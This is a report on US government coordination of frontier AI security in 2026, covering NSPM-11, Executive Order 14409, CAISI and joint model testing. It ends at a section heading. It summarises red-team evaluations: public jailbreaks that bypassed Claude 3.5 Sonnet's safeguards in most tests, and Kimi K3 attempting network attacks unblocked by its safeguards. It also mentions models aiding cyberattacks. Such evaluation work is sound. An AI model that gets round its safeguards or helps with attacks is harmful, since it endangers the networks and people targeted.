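# How Governments Coordinate Frontier AI Security Across Defence, Intelligence and Civilian Agencies

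## Why no single agency can secure frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of them, but governments still have to worry about who might steal them, what harm they could do in the wrong hands, and whether soldiers and intelligence analysts can use them. No single department is responsible for all of this. Defence departments, intelligence services and civilian agencies each have some of the legal powers and knowledge, and they work under different secrecy rules and have different relationships with the companies. Coordination means getting these bodies to share models, secrets, staff and decisions while remaining separate.

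The problem became pressing in 2026. By April, the American company Anthropic had built Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that the company considered it too dangerous for public release. In May, Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) described White House plans for classified testing of such models before release. AI companies also disclosed that year that their own models had played a part in cyberattacks, as the Associated Press noted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In June, President Trump signed two documents that now shape most of the American arrangements: Executive Order 14409, on cyber defence and the testing of new models, and National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on AI in military and intelligence work.

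### Protecting models, testing them and using them

Protection has to start before a company has anything to release. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines AI security as the measures that keep AI systems confidential, intact and available "from design through deployment". The definition covers chips, data centres and training data as well as models. The most valuable thing to steal is usually a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. An adversary can also steal more slowly through a distillation attack, putting huge numbers of questions to a model and training a cheaper one on the answers. Trump told agencies to form partnerships with companies against such threats, and suggested that agencies share threat intelligence, help to vet staff, run joint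 mock attacks and strengthen data centres' defences.

Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The main American body that does this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers want those versions because safeguards often make a model refuse a task, which hides whether it could have done it.

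It also means government staff work with the version of a model that a thief would most want. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a related warning about the June order, that attackers have a new reason to target federal systems if those systems hold sensitive model details alongside data on cyber threats.

Defence and intelligence agencies also use frontier AI. In a White House memorandum, Trump told them to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors and to close the gap between what is available to the public and to national security staff. He also told them to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company could disable or secretly alter a system on which troops depend.

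These jobs conflict because an evaluator wants time before release, a military user wants the model immediately, and whoever guards the weights wants as few copies as possible. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 illustrates the difficulty. The department demanded Claude, Anthropic's main family of models, for "all lawful purposes", the company insisted on exceptions, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. Yet Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed in April that the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency inside the same department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model. The NSA's British counterparts had said they had access to the model through the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute.

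### What each agency brings and what it lacks

The Defense Department, which executive documents have called the Department of War since September 2025, needs frontier models for its operations. Its staff know what a commander would want from a model, and they have networks to run it on. The department's budget also gives it leverage over vendors, and in NSPM-11 Trump told officials to use that leverage by ending contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. But a company may be uncomfortable volunteering its model's weaknesses to a customer with that power.

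Intelligence agencies know what adversaries are doing. NSA staff break into foreign networks and help defend the government's most sensitive ones, so they can judge whether a model's hacking ability would matter to a professional hacker. Under the June order, the NSA Director decides which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability and so count as "covered frontier models". The NSA also uses AI, which Defense One (2026) described as a growing part of day-to-day work in spy offices.

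Bringing in the NSA leaves outsiders able to see very little. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to all models, but he did not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, published by Tech Policy Press, objects to the use of a classified threshold. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers where they think it appropriate, but an outside scientist who doubts the threshold has no right to see it.

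CAISI's strengths are nearly the opposite. The Commerce Department made it industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI, and its parent institute, NIST, specializes in measurement. CAISI staff can also publish their work. For example, NIST posted a notice of CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The comparison used nine public benchmarks, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, so other researchers could in principle check the ranking.

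That freedom to publish depended on CAISI's superiors. In June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office raised reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. By November, the Associated Press was describing CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. The halt was probably not total, since NIST's website carries a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. In late October, the company Scale also published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The restriction may have applied mainly to results about American models, but there is too little published evidence to be sure.

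CAISI also has a small budget of $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House subcommittee that CAISI could use more resources and that the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that it also lacks authority and influence.

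None of these bodies knows nuclear-weapon design as deeply as the Energy Department's weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The government looks to health agencies such as the National Institutes of Health for disease and biological research. Both the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health belong to the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes to test models for national-security risks. But a weapons physicist or virologist who recognises a dangerous answer has no say over the model that produced it. The health agencies and CAISI also have no obvious role in White House planning for military and intelligence AI. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to fifteen officials, including the Secretary of Energy but not the Secretaries of Commerce and of Health.

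### Where the legal lines run

American law separates military from intelligence work even where the same people could do both. Title 10 of the US Code holds most of the law on the armed forces, which take orders from the President through the Secretary of Defense. Title 50 holds much of the law on intelligence, including the requirement that the President approve covert action and inform Congress of it. The body of law that applies to an operation affects who can order it and which congressional committees oversee it.

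For frontier AI, a more immediate limit is that US intelligence agencies face tight restrictions on collecting information about Americans, including the companies leading US AI development. The NSA can study a laboratory in Beijing as an intelligence target, but it cannot treat one in San Francisco that way and normally needs the company's cooperation. NSPM-11 is consistent with this limit, since its security partnerships are for "willing private-sector companies".

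Responsibility for defending federal computer systems also depends on the type of system. National security systems are those the government uses for intelligence, military command and weapons, or classified information. An ordinary payroll system does not count, even at the Pentagon. Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigned the cyber defence of national security systems to an interagency committee and the defence of the Defense Department's own systems to its Secretary. It assigned civilian federal systems to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, which can issue binding directives to civilian agencies.

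The same model is therefore subject to different rules at the Agriculture Department and the CIA, and the order does not make a test passed under one set of rules count under the other. Congress has also required separate testing standards for publicly available models that intelligence agencies host in classified settings, according to the summary in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*. However, Trump asked in NSPM-11 for a policy on AI in national security systems that would be as consistent with the civilian rules as appropriate.

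CAISI works through voluntary agreements, according to its mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It is not a regulator, and it cannot compel a company to hand over a model, or delay or recall one. Trump wrote into the June order that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. When CAISI signed new agreements with developers in May, officials were not blocking releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

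The government can force a company to restrict a model, but the people who test models don't hold that power. The Congressional Research Service noted that by early July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Transformer describes export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Commerce Department formally made the decision to impose them, but CAISI, the part of the department that tests models, was only peripherally involved.

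### One model with two dangerous skills

Suppose an American company finishes a model and finds in its own tests that the model writes working attacks on common software and gives more specific answers about nuclear-weapon design than any textbook. The company tells the government. The table sets out who could do what next.

| | Hacking | Nuclear design |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see the threat data | Cleared staff at the NSA and other intelligence agencies; CISA, for attacks on civilian networks | People cleared for nuclear-weapon secrets, chiefly in the Energy Department and its laboratories, with some in defence and intelligence |
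| Who has the model | The company, which gives the government access by agreement | The company, on the same terms |
| Who can test it | CAISI, with unclassified tests; the NSA, against the classified benchmark | Weapons scientists in a classified setting, with access that CAISI can help to arrange |
| Who can act on the result | The company; CISA and the Treasury, which can help to get software flaws patched; the Commerce Department, through export controls | The company; the Commerce Department, through export controls |

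Testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons is difficult, partly because of secrecy law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapon design is classified as soon as anyone produces it, and an ordinary Top Secret clearance is not enough to see it. A CAISI tester without the right clearance can question the model but cannot reliably grade its answers. A weapons scientist can grade them but cannot tell an uncleared engineer at the company which sentence was correct, because confirming it would reveal a secret. The engineer then has to fix the fault without being told what it is.

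The order is also less useful for nuclear risks because its benchmark measures only cyber capability. If the imaginary model were poor at hacking but excellent at nuclear weapons work, the order would give the NSA Director no grounds to designate it, and the provision for up to 30 days of early government access would not apply. CAISI's mission statement gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks it works on. The examples don't include nuclear weapons, though the wording leaves room for them. In practice, the nuclear test would depend on CAISI's agreements with developers, which support work in classified environments and allow evaluators from other agencies to take part.

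Someone would still have to bring the model and the secret questions together. Companies have good reason to keep their model weights off outside networks, and the Energy Department has at least as much reason to keep weapons questions off company networks. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST and the non-profit OpenMined are working on ways to evaluate a system when the parties cannot share the data, the model or the benchmark. Until such methods are shown to work on material this sensitive, people with security clearances will more likely run the tests in a secure room, and they will have to come from more than one agency.

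### Lead agencies, double posts and borrowed staff

Governments coordinate these scattered powers partly by assigning roles and partly by moving people. A lead agency is responsible for a task that several agencies contribute to. The Treasury, for instance, leads the June order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and the NSA and CISA are among the contributors. A dual-hatted official holds two posts at once, each with its own authority. In November 2026, for example, the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director.

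An integrated deputy is a second-in-command who comes from another agency and has a place in the host agency's chain of command. Secondment, which Americans usually call a detail, is the loan of a person who remains the home agency's employee. The difference matters most when the two agencies disagree, because an integrated deputy can give orders inside the host agency, while a secondee can usually only advise.

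## How laws and presidential directives divide the work

Congress creates agencies and gives them powers and money, but it rarely settles how several of them should share a new task. Presidents usually do that by directive, a written instruction to the executive branch. A president can use a directive to tell agencies how to apply their existing powers, but not to give them new powers. In NSPM-11, his June 2026 memorandum on military and intelligence AI, Trump included the usual clause that nothing in it impairs a department's legal authority. He also made the work depend on the money Congress provides.

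Presidents can issue and cancel directives quickly. Trump rescinded his predecessor's main memorandum on AI and national security with one sentence of NSPM-11. He could not have cancelled Congress's testing requirement for intelligence agencies' models that way, because it is in the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act, the yearly law on defence policy.

### What each office can block

Most instructions in a directive name an output, a lead, other offices to involve, and a deadline. For example, Trump gave the head of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, 120 days to start building a reserve of outside AI experts for national security work. That official must act "in coordination with" the Secretary of Homeland Security and "in consultation with" a much longer list of officials, including the Defense Secretary, the White House budget director and the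 Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the intelligence agencies.

Trump's memorandum defines eleven terms but neither of these phrases, so officials must rely on custom. An office that must coordinate normally sees the draft before it goes out, and the lead has to settle its objection or take the dispute to someone more senior. When the lead is short of time, an objection can be close to a veto. A consulted office gives its opinion, which the lead is free to ignore. Reviewers see finished work and can hold it up or send it back. An office that a directive doesn't mention can't block anything, although the lead may still ask for its opinion.

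Joint leads have the most power because each can refuse to agree to the common text. They are also responsible for meeting the deadline. NSPM-11 has no stated penalty for missing a deadline and no rule for cases where a coordinating office delays a draft.

### The 2024 memorandum

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, divided the testing of models by secrecy and by subject. President Biden signed it on 24 October 2024, and Trump later rescinded it.

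The AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, led the unclassified tests and was the companies' primary government contact for voluntary testing before and after release. Its subjects included cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act on their own. Biden assigned nuclear risk to the Energy Department instead, which may be why CAISI's mission statement today doesn't include nuclear weapons among its examples.

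The classified tests went to agencies that already held the relevant secrets. The NSA's AI Security Center, which works with industry and other agencies to protect AI systems, had 120 days to develop fast tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency had the same time to develop fast tests for nuclear and radiological risks. It also had to work out how to move a company's model into its facilities, both legally and technically. The Energy and Homeland Security departments and the institute first had to write a roadmap for classified tests on chemical and biological weapons.

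Biden included two rules to coordinate these testers. Any agency that ran or funded safety tests had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, as far as classification allowed. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was the main channel for telling the developer. A company would therefore deal mainly with the institute, even when the NSA or a weapons laboratory had found the problem.

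Biden let the agencies that wanted to use a model judge whether it was fit for the government's own national security work, and the institute had no part in that decision. He set up an AI National Security Coordination Group to bring the agencies' policies closer together. Its members were chief AI officers, who manage each agency's use of AI, and those of the Defense Department and the DNI's office co-chaired it. Eleven offices had to take part, including the State Department, the CIA and the NSA. The Commerce Department was not one of them, but any agency on the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for those systems, could send its chief AI officer as a full member.

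The group was to consider how to harmonise the rules for approving, buying, using and evaluating AI on national security systems, and to report every year for at least five years. It also had to create a Talent Committee to standardise how agencies hired and kept AI specialists. The group could not order an agency to change anything.

The timing was poor because it left Biden relying on his successor's officials to carry out most of what he had ordered. The group had until 8 December 2024 to form and until 22 January 2025, two days after Trump took office, to create the Talent Committee. The deadlines for the new cyber and nuclear tests fell a month after that.

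### NSPM-11 and the offices it names

Trump's replacement memorandum has four pillars. "Adoption" means getting frontier models to national security staff without delay. "Adaptation" means starting from commercial or open-source technology from many suppliers, and building inside government where security or the mission rules that out. Under "assurance", agencies must test systems rigorously and make sure they are reliable and controllable. "Accountability" leaves commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, and bars unlawful surveillance and censorship. Trump did not rank the pillars, so officials can cite the memorandum to support either more testing or faster deployment.

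He then set eleven tasks with deadlines. The Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gives 5 June as the official date, so the 90-day tasks were due on 3 September and the 120-day tasks on 3 October.

| Output | Lead | Other offices with a say |
|---|---|---|
| **Due 3 September 2026** | | |
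| Update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | Defense Secretary | None named |
| Policy on governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; budget director | Coordinate: science adviser. Consult: heads of relevant intelligence agencies |
| Classified annex | None named | None named |
| Roadmap for computing power, including an AI test range | Science adviser; budget director | Coordinate: Defense Secretary, Energy Secretary, DNI, NSA Director. Consult: others as appropriate |
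| **Due 3 October 2026** | | |
| Faster purchasing of models from several vendors | Defense Secretary; DNI; heads of agencies with intelligence arms | None named |
| Security partnerships with AI companies | Defense Secretary; Energy Secretary; DNI; NSA Director, through the AI Security Center | Consult: science adviser |
| Shared exchanges of data and models | DNI; Defense Secretary; Energy Secretary; NSA Director | None named |
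| Reserve of outside AI experts | Personnel director | Coordinate: Homeland Security Secretary. Consult: seven named officials and relevant intelligence agencies |
| Training curriculum | DNI; Defense Secretary | Coordinate: budget director, intelligence agencies |
| AI security strategy and baseline practices | DNI; Defense Secretary; NSA Director | Coordinate: Homeland Security, Energy and Treasury secretaries. Review: four White House offices |
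| Common test methods | Defense Secretary, through the NSA Director; DNI | Review: science adviser, National Cyber Director |

The data and model exchanges are meant to work across "multiple enclaves", meaning networks that agencies keep apart for security. If they succeed, an analyst at one agency could use a model that another agency had already adapted, so agencies would not each pay for the same work. The partnerships could be harder on companies, because four leads can approach the same company about security and Trump asked agencies to coordinate those approaches only "when practicable".

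Section 5(e), on the security strategy, involves the most offices. Its three leads must write a plan for managing AI risk and guidance setting baseline security practices for all agencies with national security work. The section names both the Defense Secretary and the NSA Director. The Director works for the Secretary but is also the National Manager for national security systems, a role that covers such systems at every agency.

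If a draft rule required every model used for classified work to log the questions people ask it, the Energy Department might object that logs from its weapons laboratories would become a collection of nuclear secrets. As a coordinating department, it can raise that objection while the leads are still drafting, as can the Treasury and Homeland Security. The draft then goes to the science adviser, the budget director, the National Cyber Director and the national security adviser "for review prior to publication". Trump did not explicitly require their approval, but few departments would publish a security rule over the objection of the office that reviews their budget.

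The Commerce Department is not among these ten offices, and Trump did not name the Commerce Secretary anywhere in the memorandum. Absence from the list of addressees alone would be weak evidence that the department has no role, because the list also omits the NSA Director, who has a part in five of the tasks. The department's CAISI has experience testing models but no formal say in the government's common methods for testing national security AI. Agencies also no longer have to share their test results with CAISI, unless the classified annex contains a similar rule.

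Commerce kept some indirect influence through a second memorandum that month, on the cyber defence of national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) makes the standards of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, the minimum for those systems unless the Committee on National Security Systems decides otherwise. A NIST standard for securing AI models could therefore apply to classified networks, even though Commerce has no seat on the committee and its Secretary may only recommend an adviser to it.

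The committee matters because agencies that own or operate national security systems must comply with its directives, a much stronger obligation than having to coordinate. Its four members are the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the intelligence community and the federal government as a whole, and the NSA Director's deputy for national security systems. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. The NSA also supplies the permanent secretariat, which probably gives the agency more influence than its single seat would.

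The NSA Director can act alone in an emergency and order any agency to protect a threatened national security system. But Trump gave the committee more power over standing rules. He told it to decide which of the NSA's existing binding directives to keep and to incorporate them into its own directives where appropriate. The NSA would then withdraw the originals.

### What came of the deadlines

The update to the autonomous weapons directive was the output most likely to attract attention, and there seems to be no public report that the Pentagon issued it by 3 September or in the weeks after. A lack of public reports would prove little about whether several of the other outputs were completed, because the annex is classified and the test methods are to be published only "where appropriate".

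Some Pentagon actions fit the memorandum but did not clearly result from it. New rules on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September, but MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* does not connect them to NSPM-11. The department had already started buying from several vendors. In May, it signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

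Biden's NSM-25 would have made progress easier to follow, at least for the White House, because it required the main departments to report to the President every year on what they had done for each task. NSPM-11 includes an annual review of each agency's guidance but no general progress report.

### Inside the Defense Department

The Defense Department also has to coordinate AI work among its own offices and services. Months before NSPM-11, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a reorganization of the department's AI bodies in a speech at SpaceX's Texas headquarters, the War Department reported. He named Cameron Stanley to lead the chief digital and AI office, and told the office to measure how quickly the main AI projects reach users and to report at least monthly. He also gave the military services and other parts of the department 30 days to send the office a catalogue of their data,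 which he said included intelligence data.

A "barrier removal SWAT team" in the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering can waive any requirement that isn't in statute and take other obstacles to the Deputy Secretary. Unlike an office with only a right to coordinate, the team can remove another office's objection as well as raise its own. Hegseth counted "test and evaluation" among the barriers, alongside data sharing, contracting and the approvals a system needs before it can run on a network.

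That could cause trouble for the assurance pillar, because the security practices and test methods that Trump ordered in June are not required by statute. The team presumably can't waive a presidential instruction, but it is less clear whether it could waive a Pentagon test that exists to carry one out.

Other officials still add requirements. The chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued the software rules. According to MeriTalk, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-made change to functions critical to security or safety. Staff may not put non-public information into generative AI tools outside the department's own systems.

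In September, Hegseth also set rules for offices that don't answer requests. His memorandum on counter-drone equipment, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, put the chief digital and AI officer in charge of setting up a single process for approvals to operate and connect. Anyone who rejects a commander's request must sign an explanation. If an approver hasn't replied within 30 days, the requester must tell the Secretary's front office. Hegseth can impose these rules because everyone involved works for him, but nobody below the President could impose them on both the Treasury and the NSA.

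In an October memorandum, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg complained that the department's outdated procedures lead to wrong classifications and keep offices from using each other's data. To address this, he set out a pilot of AI-aided classification tools, ExecutiveGov reported, with the Air Force Secretary as "executive agent", the official who does a job on behalf of the whole department. If the pilot works, it could also help with the shared data exchanges, since agencies can't pool material when they disagree about its classification.

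### Speed and its critics

To justify moving faster, Trump argues that earlier administrations slowed adoption with bureaucracy and left the military dependent on single vendors, while rivals fielded their own systems with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that demand for AI within the national security agencies is surging. Biden's memorandum gave a working group 210 days to recommend purchasing changes to a regulatory council, which would then consider amending the rules, whereas Trump's gave agencies 120 days to change their own processes.

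Rocco, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the memorandum in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* as a way to modernise defence and intelligence institutions. The Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects to Trump's removal of the framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum. The framework prohibited some uses of AI, identified others as high-impact, and set minimum practices for managing their risks. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 has general language about rights but hardly any instruction on how to protect them. EPIC was writing four days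 after the signing, and the governance policy due in September could have filled part of that gap. But Trump did not require the new policy to prohibit any uses or add scrutiny for risky ones, so the objection has merit whatever the committee wrote.

EPIC also notes that the privacy passages refer to "American citizens", although the law protects many noncitizens too. A memorandum can't take those protections away, but the risk is that an agency lawyer copies the narrower phrase into guidance that analysts then follow.

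Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, give a more mixed verdict in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Both see value in the memorandum. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks it treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. He says Trump has brought frontier testing in-house, whereas Biden sent it through a civilian standards body.

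Biden left agencies to evaluate the AI they wanted to use and gave the civilian institute the separate job of testing whether commercial models endangered the public. Much of that division remains under Trump. NSPM-11 mainly covers agencies' own use of AI, while CAISI still tests commercial models under its agreements with developers. Trump addressed the most dangerous hacking models in Executive Order 14409. The bigger change is that the two kinds of testing are no longer formally linked.

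Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change, which fits this reading. He supports the emphasis on commanders' responsibility and thinks updating the weapons directive is sensible, but he has doubts about implementation. A system that relies on responsible officials works only if they respect checks on their power, and Horowitz argues that this White House has behaved as if executive power has no limits. He also asks how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's technology after the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic.

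Nguyen worries most that nobody has settled whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use. Trump barred unlawful domestic surveillance, but an official who wants to run a new kind of search on Americans' data can first ask a government lawyer whether it is unlawful. Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban and the testing requirements into law, and to pay for independent evaluation.

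## Joint testing led by a civilian agency

Biden's 2024 memorandum assigned different tests to different agencies, but their staff still needed a way to work together. On 20 November 2024, less than a month after he signed it, the AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The institute, a small civilian office that was renamed CAISI in June 2025, chaired the taskforce, whose members included the Pentagon and the NSA.

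The taskforce's first members came from five departments, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. They were Commerce; Defense, with its chief digital and AI office and the NSA; Energy, with ten national laboratories; Homeland Security, with CISA; and the health department, through the National Institutes of Health. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

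The Department of Energy's version of the announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), names the laboratories. They include the three that design nuclear weapons, along with Argonne and Oak Ridge, which have some of the country's fastest supercomputers. According to PNNL (2024), Pacific Northwest National Laboratory chose as its representatives Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja expected the taskforce's experts to test models before release and help work out whether anyone could use them to cause harm.

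By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, up from an original five departments, or eight bodies if the Pentagon's AI office, the NSA and CISA are counted separately. NIST did not name the newcomers. This growth was not assured. When the taskforce was founded, Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* noted that the institute's future was in doubt because Trump intended to repeal the Biden order behind it.

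### The agreements with developers

The taskforce's members can test an unreleased commercial model only if its developer lets them, and CAISI's agreements with companies are the main way to arrange this. The institute signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They provided for access to each company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Both agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding.

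CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. The full texts don't appear to be public, so it is hard to tell how much the companies' commitments changed. In 2024, NIST described the agreements mostly in terms of safety risks and how to reduce them. By 2026, it was stressing national security and the need for officials to understand "the state of international AI competition".

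On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. These agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and other research. In the same announcement, NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, but it did not list them or say how many involved other agencies. The total is therefore better evidence that companies were sharing models with CAISI than that agencies were testing them together.

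Later that month, White House officials told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The testing seems to have continued, since two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that CAISI was still evaluating frontier models.

### From agreement to findings

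One of the best-documented tests under these agreements took place in October 2024, shortly before Anthropic released an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The taskforce was formed a few weeks later, so the test shows the basic process without specialists from other American agencies.

Anthropic first gave the American and British institutes access for a limited period. Testers can have access to a model without receiving its weights. In its more recent work on OpenAI and Anthropic models, CAISI sent its questions through cloud services, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). This lets the company keep the weights on its own systems, which reduces the risk of theft, although the testers still need a secure connection.

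The testers and the developer also have to agree on which safeguards to turn off. System-level safeguards are filters around a model, which might block a question about hacking before the model answers it. Model-level safeguards are the refusals that a model learns in training. When CAISI compared the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with three American models, it tested the American models without their filters but with their trained refusals intact, so their scores could still understate what they can do. For tests of the safeguards themselves, CAISI used versions with the filters on to find out what an ordinary user could get from the models.

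The two institutes ran separate tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They asked the model questions, gave it tasks to carry out with software tools, had scientists watch it work, and tried to get round its safeguards. They also compared it with three earlier models.

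The American institute tested hacking with 40 public challenges. Claude solved 32.5% of them, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and Claude solved 36% of the "apprentice"-level ones, compared with 29% for the best alternative. Claude therefore did slightly worse than the best rival on one set and better on the other, though NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. Testing by two teams with different challenges can at least show when a ranking depends on the choice of questions.

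The biology results show how partners can share a model without sharing everything they learn from it. The American institute found that Claude sometimes beat human experts on research questions when it had specialist biology software. The British institute did not publish its biology findings. An American weapons laboratory could presumably take part in the same way, by testing the model itself and letting CAISI publish only the unclassified results.

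Since the taskforce began, specialists from other agencies have been able to join CAISI's evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the group. If a model gave advice on making a nerve agent, for example, a government chemist could judge whether the steps would work and spot an error that an automatic grader had missed. The chemist's agency might not need its own agreement with the company, because CAISI's agreements already allow evaluators from across government.

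Some of that work has to happen in classified settings, which the agreements support, but NIST's announcement doesn't explain how or how often a company's model gets to a classified network. Having a cleared team test a copy on a government network would bring back the risk of theft that CAISI reduces by using cloud services.

When testing ends, the testers report their findings to the developer. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its public release on 22 October. The most awkward finding was that publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass safeguards, worked in most of the American institute's tests. Anthropic was free to decide how to respond.

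Outsiders can sometimes learn what came of such findings from the documents that companies publish with their models. In July 2026, Transformer noted that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer vulnerabilities, or it may have shared its findings on condition that the companies kept them private.

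### The joint test of Kimi K3

The American and British institutes worked together again in July 2026, testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They had to work quickly because Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, after which anyone could run it with the safeguards stripped out. NIST posted the results on 23 July, although CAISI had mostly stopped publishing its results by then.

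The testers used two main exercises, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets the flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage from crashing the program to taking control of it. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%, but it never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

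In the second exercise, "The Last Ones", a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

| | Average step reached, out of 32 | Attempts completed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 succeeded only once, but an attacker can keep trying, so its average may understate the danger. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. However, the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a route for the attack.

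The comparison between models also has limits. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and they based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. In its own July report, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at about 21% on that benchmark, three points lower than in the joint test. A gap of two or three points between models may therefore mean little, but the gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models is much too large to be explained this way.

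The report names no other American agency, though the taskforce's members may have helped without credit. CAISI's best-documented partner is a foreign institute rather than the NSA or an Energy Department laboratory.

### What CAISI can and cannot do as chair

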